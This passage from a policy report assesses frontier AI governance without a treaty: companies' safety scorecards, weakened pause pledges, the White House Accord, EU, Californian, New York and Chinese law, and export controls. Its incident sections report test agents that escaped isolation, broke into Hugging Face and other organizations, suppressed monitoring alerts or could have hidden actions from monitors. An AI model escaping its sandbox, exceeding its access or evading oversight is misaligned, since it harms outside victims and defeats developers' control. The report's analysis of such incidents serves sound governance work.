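No treaty limits frontier AI, so the leading companies' conduct since 2023 already shows part of the no-treaty baseline. In an idealized market, these companies would have kept their safety promises and fixed dangers before outsiders were harmed, whereas an unrestrained race would have led them to drop every precaution that slowed them down.

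### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing systems for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of a system. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Companies earned a point for each indicator they had met, according to documents they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

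Companies did better on what customers can see. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every danger the commitments listed. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The abstract gives an average of 17 percent for that commitment and the results section gives 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the individual scores.) But a zero means that a company published no evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

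High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images, many because they made no products that generate either. Companies also earned points for things they were already doing before 2023. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Without that information, the scores measure compliance, which Downs and colleagues showed is a poor guide to whether a promise had any effect.

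Companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

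*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. The Midas Project had earlier judged the best framework less harshly, giving Anthropic a B-, but it also found the risk thresholds vague, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

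A company can also do less than its framework describes. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

The most recent broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, one improved, four declined and three kept the same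 grade.

| Company | Kept White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

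The index rewards some choices that are open to dispute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. The experts also depend on what companies disclose, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

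The gap between the first two columns of scores is partly because the second standard was harder to meet. The White House asked for little, and the leading companies did most of it. Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with the practice of industries that have had decades to learn, and they call their benchmark aspirational. Citing the median of 18 percent as proof that a treaty would do better would be an example of the nirvana fallacy. A fairer yardstick is the 54 percent, three times the median, that a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion. Each of those provisions is feasible for at least one company, and competition had not led the others to adopt them.

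### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it originally committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

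Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* makes a similar argument, in which a careful leader loses to a less careful follower. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made restraint conditional on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies measuring their risks against those of competitors could lower their standards together.

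A promise to stop doesn't constrain a company until it has a system dangerous enough to trigger the promise. Anthropic changed its policy about six weeks before it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company at first gave it only to a few trusted organizations. The timing is consistent with Anthropic abandoning a promise that was about to constrain it, but doesn't prove that this was the reason. The policy change alone would not lead anyone to expect such a restricted release.

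Since the change, Anthropic has kept a public log of revisions to its safety goals. In one entry, it writes that early discussions left it skeptical that isolated networks are feasible within the next year or two, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The log helps outsiders see when a goal slips, but it does not oblige the company to meet its goals.

### Systems that got out during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR counted about 1,200 of them in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and found that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced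 it to its own agents.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organizations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. SBS News reported that the government was notified months after the access. Any duty to notify the government sooner would have come from national law.

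By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

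These cases do not fit the idealized market well. Customers do not see the tests and research in which the agents caused trouble, and the organizations the agents entered had not chosen to take part. A buyer comparing chatbots would have had no reason to reward the developer with the better-isolated test environment.

The race baseline does not fit perfectly either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some incidents that outsiders might never have traced to them, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate and publish criticism. The Russian magazine Profile (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 organizations formed an alliance, initiated by Nvidia, to develop security standards for AI agents. Such standards could spread without a government order, but their value will depend on whether the developers that most need them adopt them.

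### The pauses of August and September

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

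OpenAI accepted precautions that a company interested only in speed would not have tolerated for long. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring would add 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models covered. It also expects its teams to pause an activity if reviewers cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is a false alarm.

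Despite these safeguards, a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors, which is encouraging, but the company was assessing its own defenses.

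OpenAI alone decided when each pause would start and when its defenses were good enough to end it. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate, although American rivals are closer. The pauses therefore show that a leading company will give up a few weeks to repair specific weaknesses, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year because a general problem, such as alignment, remained unsolved.

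### Why the companies held back

OpenAI's August pause followed both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the Critical threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. The evidence about Astra would have been a reason to pause even if no agent had escaped, but the two came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

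Legal liability probably played some part. A company whose agents have entered other organizations' computers has reason to prevent it from happening again, and OpenAI and Google were already facing lawsuits from families who blamed chatbots for suicides. Liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and sue. It gives a company less reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for the company or the courts to compensate the victims.

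The dates of the September pause are relevant to whether OpenAI was protecting its reputation. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts the start of the pause on 20 September, which OpenAI says was the day of the escape. Newspapers reported the pause several days later. If the pause began then, OpenAI acted before any public outcry about that escape. However, the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. After July, OpenAI could also expect the public to learn of any further escape.

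Fear of new federal legislation is a weaker explanation. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that President Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders were asking for it. But the government had already shown that it could intervene under existing powers. In June 2026 it restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Government intervention therefore explains some of what looks like corporate caution in 2026, and companies may have held back in the autumn to avoid further intervention.

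The best evidence of concern about the risk itself is Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos only to a few organizations. Anthropic did this two months before the government's restrictions and before the company had disclosed any break-in by its models. But a wider release could have exposed Anthropic to blame for attacks by its users, so concern about the risk is hard to separate from concern about blame.

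The cause of a company's restraint matters for the baseline mainly because it affects how long the restraint will last and which dangers it will cover. Restraint due to liability or government pressure depends on national institutions that would exist without a treaty. If it comes from the beliefs of a few executives, it could disappear when they are replaced or a competitor pulls ahead. Based on the record so far, a realistic baseline should include short pauses after accidents and limits on releasing models with obvious uses for hackers. It should not include a long pause by one company acting alone, because no leading company has attempted one and the four that had pledged to pause unilaterally have weakened or voided those pledges.

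### Calls to slow down together

Several companies say they would accept a longer pause if others joined. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached many conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

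Dario Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk also backed the call. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Trump dismissed the concerns and blamed them on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

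If the executives mean what they say, these conditional offers fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where light penalties might be enough to secure joint restraint. But a company that wanted to appear responsible without giving anything up could make the same offer, confident that China and the United States would not soon agree on terms. Accepting evaluators is stronger evidence of good faith because it carries some risk for the company even if no other company does the same.

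### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

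In the Accord's text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess it, and an independent committee of the board would oversee all of this. None of these layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, so the Accord does not replace the pause pledges that companies had weakened.

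The Accord could still improve on existing practice. OpenAI was already monitoring its models closely, so the first layer requires little more of it. Internal and external checks are a bigger change, because Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks especially weak on audits and independent oversight. The signatories also acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. If Congress did so, the Accord would have been a step toward national regulation, which a realistic baseline has to include.

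In October Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the administration's approach as light regulation. After the task force's first meeting, its chairman, Jay Clayton, said it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure that companies carry out the AI Responsibility Accord. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the article on the conservative website RedState that quoted him, did not describe any penalties.

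The six companies had promised to appoint auditors, but they agreed on a firm date only when they met the task force on 3 December, two months after signing. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

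Much will depend on what those auditors examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes two methods. An auditor can grade a company directly on its general promises, but then has a lot of room to decide what they mean. Alternatively, the auditor can check specific controls based on those promises, but the company, or a firm it hires, would normally identify or design the controls before the review. A company with undemanding controls could then pass its audit while a stricter competitor fails.

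## National regulation as it is written and enforced

The companies that signed the White House Accord must also obey AI laws in Europe, California and other places where they do business. The no-treaty baseline should include these laws with their gaps, and only as much enforcement as governments actually provide. Laws that have passed but do not yet apply deserve less weight, because legislators sometimes postpone or weaken them.

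| Law | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | **In force** since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices | **Enacted**, starting in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | **In force** since January 2026 |
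| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | **Enacted**, starting in January 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | **In force** since August 2023 |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they used for training, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most capable models have further duties. These include having outside experts test the models, monitoring them after release and reporting incidents, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic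 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The European Commission gained the power to enforce this chapter on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

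The Commission had 36 people in its evaluation unit when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

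Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a stricter reporting rule would not help unless companies also had to monitor their agents better.

A group of civil society organizations and researchers has urged European leaders to use the Commission's full powers, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also want the EU to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Asked about next steps, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never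 go further, but an advocate of national law cannot yet treat a possible fine of hundreds of millions of euros as if the Commission had already imposed one.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to the amending law, the reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension.

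The delay did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models, so the claim that Europe has suspended its AI law is wrong about the systems most relevant to a treaty. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That maximum is more than twice the maximum fine for a developer that fails to manage the risks of a frontier model.

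### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These developers must also give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. The law also protects employees who report problems.

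In California, any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The definition is narrow, and a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

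Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to recommend changes. He asked how the state could require companies to report a wider range of incidents, accept outside evaluators and have their frameworks independently verified, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also asked for a stricter law and supports mandatory monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could compromise another organization's confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reported that the state published its recommendations on 18 November, but they are not binding until legislators act on them.

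Another California proposal, SB 813, relies on private certification. As introduced in 2025, it called for the attorney general to designate independent organizations to certify AI models, and it offered developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. This could bring in expertise that the state lacks, but it could also weaken liability, one of the few pressures that already make companies careful.

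California has so far used older laws against OpenAI. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

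According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more. No court has ruled on any of this.

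Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act) have passed laws that Jefferson Public Radio describes as similar to California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

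### The attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

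Federal pressure may have changed state law anyway. Utah's legislature considered a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the White House as writing in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original. Both states may have had other reasons, but an analyst who looks only at statutes and rulings would miss this kind of influence.

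A House draft of June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas central to SB 53: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a federal minimum that would override only weaker state laws.

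Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which makes a federal floor more likely than a ban. But Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Democrats cannot reach on their own. A cautious baseline for the next two years is therefore a set of state laws that companies and the White House continue to contest, with some chance of a federal minimum.

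### China's rules on AI services

China already has binding rules on AI, although they mostly concern services for the public. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, companies are responsible for the content their systems produce. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover most internal testing.

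Newer rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents. Disabling products before the deadline is good evidence that the companies expected the government to enforce the rules.

Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, agrees that China can make its technology companies obey, but objects to what the government does with that power. Its cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws all give way to "national security" and "social stability", which in practice means the demands of the Communist Party. China therefore does regulate AI, contrary to what a skeptic might say, but an advocate would be wrong to assume that its strict rules are aimed at the same dangers as a safety treaty, since a chatbot that refuses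 to discuss politics may still help somebody write malicious software.

### One escaped model under each law

Suppose that on 10 December 2026 a San Francisco company tests the hacking ability of a model it has not released. The company sells other models in Europe and has a turnover of €20 billion. The test model escapes, uses stolen passwords to enter the computers of a software firm in Lyon, and copies the firm's files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to €2 million. The last row of the table covers the same accident between two companies in China.

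| Law | Who must be told | How soon | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, if the Act applies to the test | Without undue delay, or five days for a serious cyber breach under the EU's voluntary code | Up to €600 million |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody | 15 days if the incident qualified | Up to $1 million for failing to report |
| California's older laws | No special duty to report | None | $2,500 for each violation, court orders and loss of profits |
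| RAISE Act | Nobody yet; state officials from January 2027 if the incident qualifies | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| China's cybersecurity rules | The provincial internet regulator, by the firm whose network the model entered, if the incident is serious enough | Four hours for most firms | Up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases |

The European answer depends on a disputed reading of the law. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply its rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. A company could challenge this interpretation in court. If the official is right, the rules begin to apply only after the developer's precautions have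 failed. The fine would punish a breach of the developer's duties under the Act, such as a failure to report, rather than the break-in itself.

SB 53 might still apply if the model had deceived its developer. Under the statute, a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer could argue that a €2 million break-in doesn't show such an increase. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta describes agents inside OpenAI that suppressed monitoring alerts, which seems closer to the conduct the statute describes.

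Under both the AI Act and SB 53, the developer's report goes to officials, not to the firm in Lyon. If the stolen files contain personal data whose loss puts people at risk, European privacy law requires the firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the theft.

An incident-reporting treaty could therefore be useful even among countries that already regulate AI, because it could require the developer to warn the victim's government and give all members one definition of an incident. It would not always make reporting faster, since national law already gives most Chinese firms only four hours to report.

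### Whether strict rules spread abroad

Supporters of national law argue that a large market's rules can set standards worldwide without a treaty. Companies may find it cheaper to build one product that satisfies the strictest regulator than to maintain several versions. In Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*, the economist Raghuram Rajan describes what he calls an ideal scenario, in which American chatbots grow quickly under light rules at home and meet stricter standards when they expand to Europe. Their developers then find cheap ways to comply and bring those methods back to the United States. Rajan warns that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up.

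The record supports part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and companies have answered the Commission's questions about how they test models they build mostly in California. A market rule also binds every company that sells in that market, wherever it is based, so it is less likely to give the lead to a careless rival than a rule that binds only domestic developers, which was the dangerous case in the race model.

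The effect is weaker before a product is released. A developer can train a model in the United States, use it internally for months and sell it in Europe later or not at all. If the Commission blocked the model, Europeans would lose access to it but could still be harmed by it, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders. Restricting sales also does little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Risse makes the related point that Europe has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the systems it regulates.

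California is better placed to apply its law to testing because several leading developers work there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Legislators have already borrowed from one another. Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act used SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has suggested that state laws could become the model for a national standard. But legislatures that copy a law also copy its gaps. If others had adopted SB 53's definition word for word, a break-in that hurt nobody would have gone unreported in their jurisdictions too.

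Bad rules can spread in the same way. Risse cites an earlier Carnegie finding that at least 75 countries were using Chinese AI surveillance technology by 2019, and he thinks these exports also spread a model of government. Anyone who counts the spread of European safety rules as a benefit of having no treaty should also count the spread of surveillance as a drawback, though a treaty limited to frontier AI safety might not prevent either from spreading.

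### What different regimes can learn from each other

Rajan concludes that the world may be best served if American and European regulators keep seeing regulation differently. In his view, Europe regulates too early, when established companies dominate the debate, and the United States regulates too late, when the new industry is rich enough to shape the rules. He thinks the greatest danger may be that one side forces its rules on the other. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, defends state laws on similar grounds. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

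This case for diversity conflicts with the hope that strict rules will spread. If every developer followed Europe's rules everywhere, nobody could compare those rules with others in practice. A defender of national law can claim some of each benefit, for instance if safety tests spread while penalties still differ, but not the full value of both.

California has learned from experience with its own law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in its definition in July, and the state had recommendations ready by November. Treaty members can also revise their rules, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, but they need other governments to agree. However, California learned from an accident that killed nobody. Learning from mistakes fails if the first serious one causes a catastrophe that no government can reverse.

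Governments also need to see what happened elsewhere to learn from it. SB 53 provides for annual anonymized summaries of incidents starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, but these will contain only what developers had to report. U.S. officials are instead learning about the 2026 incidents through investigations. The FTC is conducting an industry-wide inquiry, and a coalition of 15 states has questioned OpenAI, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*. A modest agreement to share incident reports could help countries learn from their different rules without making those rules uniform.

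### What the rules cost

The most prominent estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group. Its chief economist calculated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and it does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

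The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. His argument is reasonable for the online safety laws he mentions, some of which require companies to check users' ages but limit the personal data they may collect to do so. It is much weaker against SB 53, because that law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

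Europe's small share of the AI industry is also weak evidence. Rajan suggests that the gap between Europe and the United States is proof enough. But American companies were already ahead when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Act cannot have caused that lead, though it could make catching up harder for Europe. Investment, energy prices and the size of the home market may also matter, and a simple comparison of the two economies cannot separate their effects.

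Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, rejects the choice between safety and innovation. He argues that narrow requirements, such as good documentation and clear accountability, can achieve most of the safety with little loss of innovation. His article is a legal analysis and doesn't measure either effect. The debate still lacks an independent estimate of what SB 53 or the AI Act's general-purpose rules have cost a frontier developer, or how long they have delayed any model.

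OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would need 20 percent more computing power, which gives some idea of what a stricter rule could cost. Requiring every developer to monitor its models that closely would probably cost far more than requiring them to publish a framework. Even if SB 53 turned out to be cheap, its cost would be a poor guide to that of national laws strong enough to prevent the incidents of 2026, or of a treaty that stopped large training runs altogether.

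## Export controls and their measured effects

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Like national laws, these controls belong in the no-treaty baseline as they have worked in practice, including smuggling and sudden policy changes.

### Thresholds, licenses and foreign suppliers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, mainly uses speed to decide which AI chips need an export license. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. Since 2023, any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a license for export to China, as have some slower chips with high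 performance for their area. BIS can judge applications case by case or presume it will refuse them.

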